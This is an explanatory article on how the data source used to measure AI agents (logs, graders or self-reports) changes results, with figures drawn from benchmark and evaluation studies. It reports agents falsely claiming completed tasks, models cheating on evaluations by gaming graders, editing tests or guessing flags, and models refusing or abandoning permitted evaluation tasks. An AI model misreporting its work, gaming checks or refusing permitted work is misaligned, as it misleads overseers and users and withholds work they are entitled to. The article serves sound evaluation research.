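# How the data source for measuring AI behaviour (logs, graders, self-report) changes the results

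## The three data sources and how each becomes a score

Researchers can use three data sources to measure how an AI system behaves, for instance how often it finishes a task or misreports its results. A log is the automatic record of the system's messages, its calls to outside tools, its outputs and the changes it made to its environment. A grader is a person or another language model that reads the output and rates or labels it. A self-report is the system's own statement about its tendencies or about the work it has just done. Each source is turned into a score in a different way.

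Two sources often give different rates for the same behaviour in the same model, and they can rank models differently. Developers now publish such figures about their own models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites system cards (the reports released with new models) in which Anthropic scores "false completion claims", and one in which OpenAI lists overclaimed success among misaligned behaviours.

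### One run, scored three ways

An agent is a language model that acts through tools. In tau2-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service, a program plays the customer, and the agent answers and calls tools that read or change a company's database. At the end, a scripted check (a fixed program that turns a record into a verdict) compares the database with the state the task required and scores the run 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that told its customer it had updated the reservation and refunded $686. The database recorded neither change, so the check scores that run 0.

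The agent's closing message is a self-report, and by that measure the same run is a success. Advani scored such messages with two keyword patterns, one for phrases that claim completion and one for phrases that admit failure or hand the customer to a human. A false success is a claim that a task is complete when the environment's final state shows that it is not. Advani labelled a failed run a false success when its message matched only the claim pattern.

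A grader works from the transcript, the readable part of the log. Advani asked five model graders (usually called LLM judges) whether the agent had completed the task, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 1. A "yes" at confidence 0.9 became a false-success score of 0.1, and a "no" at 0.9 became a score of 0.9. The transcript normally includes the agent's closing message, so this source is not independent of the self-report. Confident completion language raised the graders' completion scores by 0.27 to 0.36, whether or not the agent had finished the task. People can also grade transcripts. Advani had 200 failed runs labelled by hand, and the human labels matched the keyword labels in 91.5% of them.

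The score is the share of runs judged successful. In the airline part of Advani's collection, 1,404 of 1,797 runs (78%) passed the database check. In 45% of the 393 runs that failed, the agent claimed success in its closing message. If the agents also claimed success in every run that passed, counting those claims would give a completion rate of about 88%, ten percentage points higher than the database check.

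Even two checks of the same log can disagree about what happened. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers altered a web shop to send a forged success code to an agent that was returning a product. Gemini 3.1 Pro received the code and declared the run finished at step five without looking at the order status. A check that searched the tool responses for success codes would pass this run, but a check of the order would fail it. Self-reports also cover more than task completion. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a coding agent's report can misdescribe what the agent observed or what a file contains even when the task succeeded. A check of the final state provides nothing to compare those descriptions with.

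### What the number stands for

A construct is the behaviour or tendency that researchers want a measurement to capture. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) distinguishes a score on a set of maths questions from the ability to do mathematics, which is what users care about. The airline run bears on at least two constructs, competence at the task and honesty about the result. The database check alone is evidence about competence, but judging honesty requires both the check and the closing message.

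A source's level for a model is the rate or average score it gives that model, and its ranking is the order in which it places several models. A buyer choosing between two agents may need only the ranking, but a hospital deciding whether an agent is safe enough to use needs the level.

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements by one source agree, and validity is how well they capture the construct. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) illustrates the difference with thermometers. A thermometer that gives three very different temperatures for the same healthy person is unreliable and therefore useless for detecting fever. A clinical thermometer in boiling water stays perfectly steady at its maximum, but that reading provides almost no information about the water. Low reliability also limits how much validity can be demonstrated,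 because a measure's correlation with a criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. A reliability of 0.40, for example, caps the correlation at about 0.63.

Graders can look highly reliable because of how the test software works. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) had model graders score the same answers several times. At first, the software between the script and the graders returned a stored copy of the earlier reply in 99.8% of the repeats, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.

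Checking a source requires reference labels, which are the verdicts that researchers treat as correct for the check. A false positive is a case where the source reports the behaviour but the reference label does not, and a false negative is the reverse. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, the agent qwen3.7-plus claimed to have completed 331 of 361 tasks, and 64 of those claims were false. By the benchmark's own scoring it solved 290 tasks, including 23 that it did not claim to have completed. The 64 false positives and 23 false negatives partly cancel, so the self-reported total is 41 too high. If there had been equal numbers of each, the total would have been correct even though many individual verdicts were wrong.

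### A score as a sum

A simple model of a score separates the ways in which a source can mislead:

score = average + true difference between models + source effect + model-by-source interaction + noise

The average is the typical level across all the models. The true difference is how far one model really is above or below that average. A source effect is a shift that the source applies equally to every model, like a strict examiner who takes a mark off every essay. Educational researchers have long estimated an examiner's severity separately from the pupil's ability, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies their methods to model graders. A model-by-source interaction is a shift that affects some models more than others. Noise is whatever changes from one run to the next.

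Suppose three models attempt the same tasks, and suppose that a scripted check gives their true completion rates. The figures are invented.

| Model | Scripted check | Self-report with a constant shift | Self-report with an uneven shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| C | 40% | 70% | 75% |

With the constant shift, every model overstates its completion by 30 points, so all three scores are far too high but the ranking is still A, B, C. With the uneven shift, the average overstatement is again 30 points, but model A overstates by 10, B by 45 and C by 35. Model A's score is 50 (average) + 10 (true difference) + 30 (source effect) − 20 (interaction) = 70. The ranking is now B, C, A, with model A last even though it completes the most tasks.

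Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between the check and the constantly shifted self-report is exactly 1, even though their levels differ by 30 points. With the uneven shift, it drops to about −0.2. Rank correlation compares positions in an order instead of the numbers themselves. Spearman's version correlates the ranks, which gives −0.5 here. Kendall's version compares the order of each pair. The two sources put B and C in the same order but reverse the other two pairs, which gives −0.33.

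Real graders show both patterns. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, and had the same five models grade the answers from 1 to 10. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as graders is close to a pure source effect. Gemini gave each of the five models between 1.10 and 1.32 points more than Claude did, and their rankings differ only in a near-tie for second place. But the grades from Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest of the five, differed from Claude's unevenly. Qwen gave the three strongest models roughly 0.6 points less than Claude did, Llama 3.3 70B 0.6 points more, and itself 2.03 points more. As a result, Qwen tied for first place under its own grading, while under Claude's it was last by more than a point.

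The same can happen with self-reports. The second agent in *CURA*, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, claimed to have completed 214 of the 361 tasks but solved 113, an overstatement of 28 percentage points, compared with 11 for qwen3.7-plus. The self-reports still rank the two agents correctly because the true gap between them is 49 points, which falls to 32 in the self-reports. If the agents had been closer together, their ranking could easily have been reversed.

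### What more data removes

Noise averages out over many runs. If model A truly completes 60% of its tasks, the measured rate will typically be off by about 5 points over 100 runs and by about half a point over 10,000. The 30-point source effect remains after 10,000 runs, but the error bar around the wrong value is narrower, which may further mislead a reader who takes a narrow error bar as a sign of accuracy.

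Anand wrote this out for model graders. When several models answer the same test items, the error in comparing them has a variance (a measure of spread) of

V(model × item) / items + V(model × grader) / graders + V(model × item × grader) / (items × graders) + V(noise) / (items × graders × repeats)

The grader's general severity does not appear because the same grader marks every model, so its effect cancels when the models are compared. If one grader marks more and more items, every term shrinks towards zero except V(model × grader), which is not divided by the number of items. Reliability, here the share of the spread in scores that reflects stable differences between models, can therefore never rise above V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × grader)), whichever pool the grader comes from. For MT-Bench questions, Anand estimated this ceiling at 0.60 with nine graders in the pool and at 0.798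 with only the six current ones, against a conventional threshold of 0.8. These estimates come from a single-author preprint and depend on the format as well as the pool. When the graders picked the better of two answers instead of marking each one, the ceiling rose to 0.986.

The grader's shift does not cancel in a single model's score, and it can far outweigh every other source of variance. In Zhu and colleagues' data for GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, the choice of questions adds 0.008 to the variance of the average score, while the choice of one grader adds 0.339.

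Using more graders helps by averaging out the biases that differ between them, but not the ones they share, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. A similar limit applies to Kearns's hope that using many separate maths benchmarks should improve the estimate of mathematical ability by the law of large numbers. This works only for errors that vary independently between benchmarks. If all the benchmarks reward the same irrelevant habit, adding more of them won't correct the error.

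### Trait and method

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test is a "trait-method unit", meaning that its scores vary partly because of the trait it is meant to measure and partly because of the method used. In one of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The scores depended far more on the method than on the trait. Someone with only the classmates' ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest, and could not have found the mistake, because a single method cannot separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the method.

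Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. Running one model grader twice tests reliability. Comparing a grader's verdicts with a database check is much closer to a test of validity, though less so if the grader has read the agent's own account of its success. Researchers still use and revise the matrix of traits and methods that Campbell and Fiske proposed, most recently in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*.

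The best-documented comparison of logs and self-reports in humans is about phone and social media use. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 66 comparisons from 44 studies that had both asked people about their media use and recorded it automatically. The correlation between self-reported and logged use was 0.38, so the two shared about 14% of their variance. Questionnaires about problematic or excessive use had a weaker correlation with logged use, at 0.25.

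Self-reports were no more accurate about the amount of use. Of 49 comparisons of averages, three self-reports fell within 5% of the log, 23 were too high and 23 were too low. Overall, people reported 21% more use than the logs showed, but the uncertainty range ran from 6% less to 54% more, so subtracting a constant would not reliably correct the error. Several of the studies found that a person's accuracy depended on how heavily they used the media, and one found that it depended on their well-being. This is the human counterpart of a model-by-source interaction. A researcher who used self-reports to study whether phones make people unhappy could therefore find a link that is partly due to errors in reporting.

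Parry and colleagues trust the logs more than self-reports, but with reservations. Some tracking tools count an app running in the background as active use, and others leave gaps when the device or its settings interfere with tracking, so errors in the logs may cause part of the discrepancy.

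## Logs and scripted checks

Logs of AI agents contain only what someone set the software to record. The phone-tracking logs that Parry and colleagues trusted more than questionnaires have the same weakness. To turn a log into a score, an evaluator must choose which events to count, what rule detects them, which runs to leave out and what to divide the count by. Each choice can change the score even when the agent's behaviour stays the same.

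### From log to number

A log can hold messages, tool calls, timestamps, error codes and the model's reasoning (the text it produces before it acts), according to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from several testing organisations.

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) searched its logs for cheating, some of the models' reasoning was missing (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, 2026). AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely produced reasoning for the action that AISI classed as cheating. If AISI had counted only runs in which the reasoning mentioned a plan to cheat, Opus 4.7 would have appeared to cheat less than a model that cheated equally often but wrote out more of its reasoning.

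Even a complete log can leave a question about the model's behaviour unanswered. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) gives an example in which a faulty calculator returns 29 when the right answer is 30. The model continues with 30, without calling the calculator again or mentioning the error. Checks for reuse of the wrong number and for verification both find nothing. These results are accurate, but they don't show whether the model noticed the mistake.

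Evaluators usually run each task several times, so they have to decide how many successes count as solving it. AISI often reports pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The usual score on tau-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark described earlier, is pass^k, the share of tasks that a model solves in all k attempts. If a model succeeds in c of n recorded attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the proportion of possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes.

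The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, while model B has an even chance on every task. Both succeed in 50% of attempts. Over five attempts at each task, A solves 50% of the tasks at least once and B solves 97%. But A solves 50% of them every time, and B solves only 3%.

The rule that detects an event can be too loose or too strict. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a check that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. The check accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, so it is perfectly reliable but invalid. As an example of a rule that is too strict, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a scoring bug in one set of software tasks that underestimated Claude Sonnet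 4.5's performance by 16%. To catch such errors, *Grading the Grader* (2026) combines a strict text pattern with a more lenient model grader and human checks.

When test software crashes and cuts a run short, the evaluator must also decide whether to include that run in the denominator of the pass rate. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) leaves such runs out of one analysis and counts them as failures in another. The choice hardly matters there, because 2,062 of the 2,073 runs in its additional experiments have scores. It could matter much more in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which analyses Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and leaves out about 27% of trials because of infrastructure failures. If half of the remaining trials passed, the pass rate over all trials could be anywhere from 36.5% (if all the missing trials would have failed) to 63.5% (if all would have passed).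 The width of this range always equals the share of missing runs.

The extremes are unlikely if crashes are random, but an agent that runs longer or heavier programs may crash the software more often, and some agents break their own environment. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on servers and networks, repeats a run that fails during setup but gives a score of zero if the agent damages the system so badly that the check cannot run. Dropping those runs would leave some of the agent's worst failures out of the results.

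Time limits cause a similar problem. In the Terminal-Bench analysis, the weakest agents mostly ran out of time instead of finishing with a wrong answer. The benchmark still checks the state they leave behind, and 11.8% of these runs pass. A longer limit could therefore raise weak agents' scores more than strong agents' scores, which would be a model-by-source interaction.

Published scores on the same benchmark are often based on different numbers of problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research organisation uses only 484 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its systems. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch calculates that its exclusions could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and the actual change for GPT-5 Mini was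 0.1 percentage points.

An invented example shows how these decisions combine. An agent makes 100 attempts. It passes 50 honestly and 5 by cheating, fails 30, refuses 5, and loses 10 to crashes in the test software.

| Rule | Passes | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every pass and every run | 55 | 100 | 55% |
| Count cheating as failure | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Count cheating as failure, drop crashes | 50 | 90 | 56% |
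| Count cheating as failure, drop crashes and refusals | 50 | 85 | 59% |
| Drop cheating, crashes and refusals | 50 | 80 | 63% |

### One model, three time horizons

The effect can be far larger with real data. The nonprofit research group METR (2026) calculated three scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that differ only in how they treat runs in which the model cheated. Each score is a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep running.

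If cheating runs count as failures, as in its standard method, METR's estimate of the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours, about 24 times the standard figure. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

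The estimates are so far apart partly because the test has few very long tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. A time horizon of 270 hours is therefore far longer than any task the model attempted. Discarding the cheating runs adds to the uncertainty, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would reveal most about the model's limits.

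The treatment of cheating also changes what the score measures. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves a task within the rules. This may understate its ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can pass the check by any means. Discarding the runs with cheating is sound only if the remaining tasks are a fair sample of what the model can do, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on the tasks it finds hardest.

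METR found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its usual agent software. The rule for scoring cheating therefore affects this model more than the others, and could change its rank as well as its score. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

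### Tests that reject correct work

On SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, but not the tests. It passes if its changes make the relevant failing tests pass without breaking the tests that already passed. The project's own developers wrote these tests to check one particular solution.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI selected the problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any they flagged. OpenAI concluded that at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions.

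In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two others that the developers had fixed at the same time. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

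OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model had failed, where broken tests are most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems with broken tests are about 16% of all 500, and the real share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

Flawed tests lower some models' scores more than others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. An equally skilled model that had never seen those notes would probably have failed, so the test can favour a model for remembering the project's later history, which has little to do with programming ability.

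OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. This estimate also depends on the data source. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a separate review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%). Both reviews covered only 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged.

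Some of the broken tasks had tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review did so for 4.1%. Tests can miss other faults too. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would not merge half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass.

An audit of failed runs can reveal correct work that a check rejected but not wrong work that it accepted, so corrections based on it can only raise scores. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own review of 150 runs, all of which the benchmarks had scored as failures. To learn whether a score is too high or too low, an evaluator also has to review a sample of passes.

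### Broken tasks and tools

Sometimes the error is in the task itself. Kirgis and colleagues examined tau-bench's 50 airline tasks. They first looked for patterns that suggested an error, such as tasks that almost no agent solved or on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Two model graders then read the logs alongside the reference answers, without seeing the scores, and the researchers checked each question by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine were inconsistent with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

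Removing these 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two figures imply that the agents solved only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks in all five attempts. Because the flawed tasks made up half of the original set, removing them nearly doubled the score. The agents might not have solved corrected versions of those tasks at the same 40% rate.

Problems with tools cause similar errors. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and others in which adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%. Whether such a failure should count against the model depends on its cause. A missing program is the evaluator's fault, but a badly formed command may show a weakness in the model.

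An agent's tools and limits affect its score even when there are no outright faults. When Epoch AI upgraded its agent software, test environments and token limits in February 2026, models did significantly better on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch's default chart now shows only results from after the upgrade. Someone comparing an old score with a new one could mistake the effect of the upgrade for progress in the models.

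### What the transcripts reveal

A pass rate alone cannot distinguish these failures from a lack of ability. AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* (2025) reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Each task was to find a hidden string called a flag. The newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

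The researchers first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks. They then counted the messages and tool calls across the transcripts, searched for telling phrases, and had GPT-4.1 label individual messages in a smaller set of runs.

They found that one model, B4, had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. The transcripts of these attempts were about 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages were variations on a refusal. B4 usually entered the refusal in the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts, and the scripted check treated each refusal as a wrong flag. Another model, B5, used a standard refusal phrase in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.

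B1, B2 and B3 gave up less openly. They would try a task for a while, then declare it unsolvable, ask for more information or give the user instructions. In the unsolved tasks the researchers scanned, 20% to 60% of these models' messages contained such statements.

In a safety evaluation, mistaking refusal for inability could be dangerous, because a different prompt might overcome the refusal. AISI thinks B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate if it had engaged with the tasks, but the data cannot show how much higher. The review was also limited because GPT-4.1 labelled messages from only ten unsolved and ten solved tasks and did not read the models' reasoning, and the researchers only spot-checked its labels.

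Transcripts can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. On the airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to let a persistent customer persuade it to break the airline's policy.

The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched its old transcripts for successes that were not genuine. *Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. It distinguishes "solution contamination", where the model finds information that reveals the answer, from "grader gaming", where the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

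In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI had three models review each transcript alongside a list of known ways to cheat, the original score and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating. CAISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases.

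| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 cybersecurity tasks) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (15 cybersecurity tasks) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These averages hide differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found grader gaming in 1% of o4-mini's runs (five cases) and in none of the other four models' runs. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same loopholes in a few tasks, which suggests that the design of those tasks mattered more than the character of any one model.

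Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI tested on Cybench tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and none of the guesses was right. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. Failed attempts do not inflate a capability score, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model follows the rules still has to count them.

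For this reason, CAISI's rates cannot be compared with those in AISI's 2026 review, which counted attempts. AISI used a model to monitor the runs and tested that monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified. All five models in the review attempted to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

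CAISI warns that reading a small sample of transcripts is not enough when the behaviour is rare. If 0.2% of runs contain successful cheating, someone who reads 100 random transcripts has an 82% chance of finding none.

### Checking the scanners

Scanners are programs and models that search transcripts for a behaviour, and they make errors too. Dubois and colleagues show how to develop one, using refusals as an example. They first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but this missed refusals that were worded differently. So they had a model read whole transcripts and sort them into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. It had to read the whole transcript because some models refuse at first and comply later.

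One recommended way to validate a scanner is to compare its labels with human labels on a sample from every category. The sample should include runs that the scanner did not flag, since only those can show what it missed. Ideally, the human raters should not know the scanner's label or what result the researchers expect. When rating a behaviour requires judgement, such as deciding how harmful an answer is, several people should rate each case.

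The usual measures are precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that the scanner flags). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In Dubois and colleagues' example, the refusal scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 samples and put 99.0% of them in the correct one of the four categories.

These results are less conclusive than they look. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence but attributes the score to Sonnet 4 in the next. One researcher supplied all the human labels. The team also rewrote the definition of an indirect refusal after seeing the validation results, then tested the revised scanner on the same validation set. Kirgis and colleagues advise testing the final version on transcripts that were not used to refine it, because a scanner adjusted to fit one set may do worse on another.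 Dubois and colleagues themselves say that nobody yet knows how large a validation set should be, how much accuracy falls as transcripts get longer, or how much a scanner's results vary between runs on the same log.

A scanner that does well in validation can still give a badly wrong rate for a rare behaviour. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. On a validation set with 200 runs of each kind, it flags 180 cheating runs and 4 honest ones, so 98% of its flags are correct. In 10,000 ordinary runs, of which 1% involve cheating, it flags 90 cheating runs and 198 honest ones. Only 31% of those flags are correct, and the scanner reports a cheating rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. Having people check every flagged run, as CAISI did for successful cheating, removes the false positives but does not find the ten cheating runs the scanner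 missed.

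## Human graders

Engineers decided which of SWE-bench's tests were broken, and human raters supplied the labels that researchers use to validate scanners. People notice faults that nobody thought to write a check for, but their verdicts depend on who they are, what the evaluator asks them and how carefully they read.

### From reading to verdict

The question human graders are asked determines what their answers measure. Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project's code, can judge whether a proposed change is good enough to merge, which gives the share of changes they would accept. Visitors to a chatbot website can judge which of two answers is better, but their votes give only a ranking, because people can prefer one answer to another even when both are wrong.

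Graders should not know which system wrote a text, since a famous name could sway them. Websites that collect votes therefore tend to reveal the models' names only after the vote. This blinding is rarely complete, because a regular user may recognise a model's style.

When several people judge the same item, the evaluator also needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose that six engineers check each test, and that each wrongly flags a sound test 10% of the time, independently of the others. If one flag is enough to reject a test, the panel will reject 47% of the sound ones. If at least four engineers must flag it, the panel will reject about 0.1% of the sound ones but miss more of the broken ones.

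### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with human review on a small scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the project developers' own tests. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and found none that a project could merge without further work.

Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not correctly do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each patch, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the tasks. The estimate is rough, and the reviewers did not grade any human patches for comparison.

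In March, METR (2026) published a larger study that corrected several of these weaknesses. METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues (the reported problems that serve as its tasks). The maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook any missing tests, which favoured the models.

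The share of patches that the maintainers would merge was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests (standard error 2.7), after adjusting for how strict the maintainers were.

The adjustment uses 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR treats that figure as the score of a competent human and divides each model's merge rate by it, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50% of the human baseline. The test scores don't change, because all the human patches pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap between test scores and merge rates is 34.9 points. The adjusted and unadjusted gaps together imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or a third after the adjustment.

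Dividing by 68% assumes that the maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. Much of their strictness seems to be a matter of taste, since they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Even when METR counted every patch that reached this lower bar as a success, the models' scores were only about half of their test scores.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A 95% interval around 68% runs from roughly 54% to 80%, which alone would put the adjusted gap anywhere from 15 to 29 points. The gap remains across that range, but the standard error of 2.7 doesn't include this uncertainty.

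The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so pytest's larger gap could reflect either higher standards at the project or a stricter reviewer.

### A different order of models

The maintainers' objections ranged from poor style to bugs and failure to solve the reported problem. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models', a difference the tests could not detect. METR also converted both sets of verdicts into 50% time horizons, the measure that varied so much depending on how cheating was treated.

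| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when graded by the tests but joint last when graded by the maintainers, so the choice of grader seems to affect some models more than others. The evidence for this is weak because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, and several of these estimates extrapolate beyond the data. METR regards only the overall difference between the test and maintainer results as robust.

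The evidence about progress is even weaker. The adjusted merge rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), a difference that is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). On scikit-learn alone, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

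A blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, went further and argued that merge rates had not improved at all since early 2025. It compared how well different lines predicted each model's merge rate from the other models' rates. A flat line had a lower error (0.0100) than METR's rising one (0.0129), but with five models this could easily happen by chance. A yes-or-no verdict can also hide progress. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality.

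### How far the merge study reaches

The agents had one attempt at each issue. Human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it, and most of the human patches in the baseline had been through that process. METR therefore does not claim that the models can't write mergeable code, and thinks that better prompts could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so the results may not hold for 2026 models.

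The study also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. A check of 31 failed patches from 27 issues found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests rejected a valid patch. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, in which 59.4% of the problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

The results differ mainly because the teams chose their samples differently. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve, whereas METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check. Suppose that 80 of the benchmark's 500 problems have tests that no model can pass. Those 80 would make up 57% of the failures of a strong model that fails 140 problems, but only 24% of the failures of a weaker model that fails 340.

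The two teams also counted different things. OpenAI asked whether a test could reject some correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular patch was acceptable. A patch that fails a broken test may have other faults. With only 27 issues, the true rate of wrong rejections could be as high as 19%, even if the issues were a random sample. At that rate, the adjusted gap between tests and maintainers would shrink to about 12 points.

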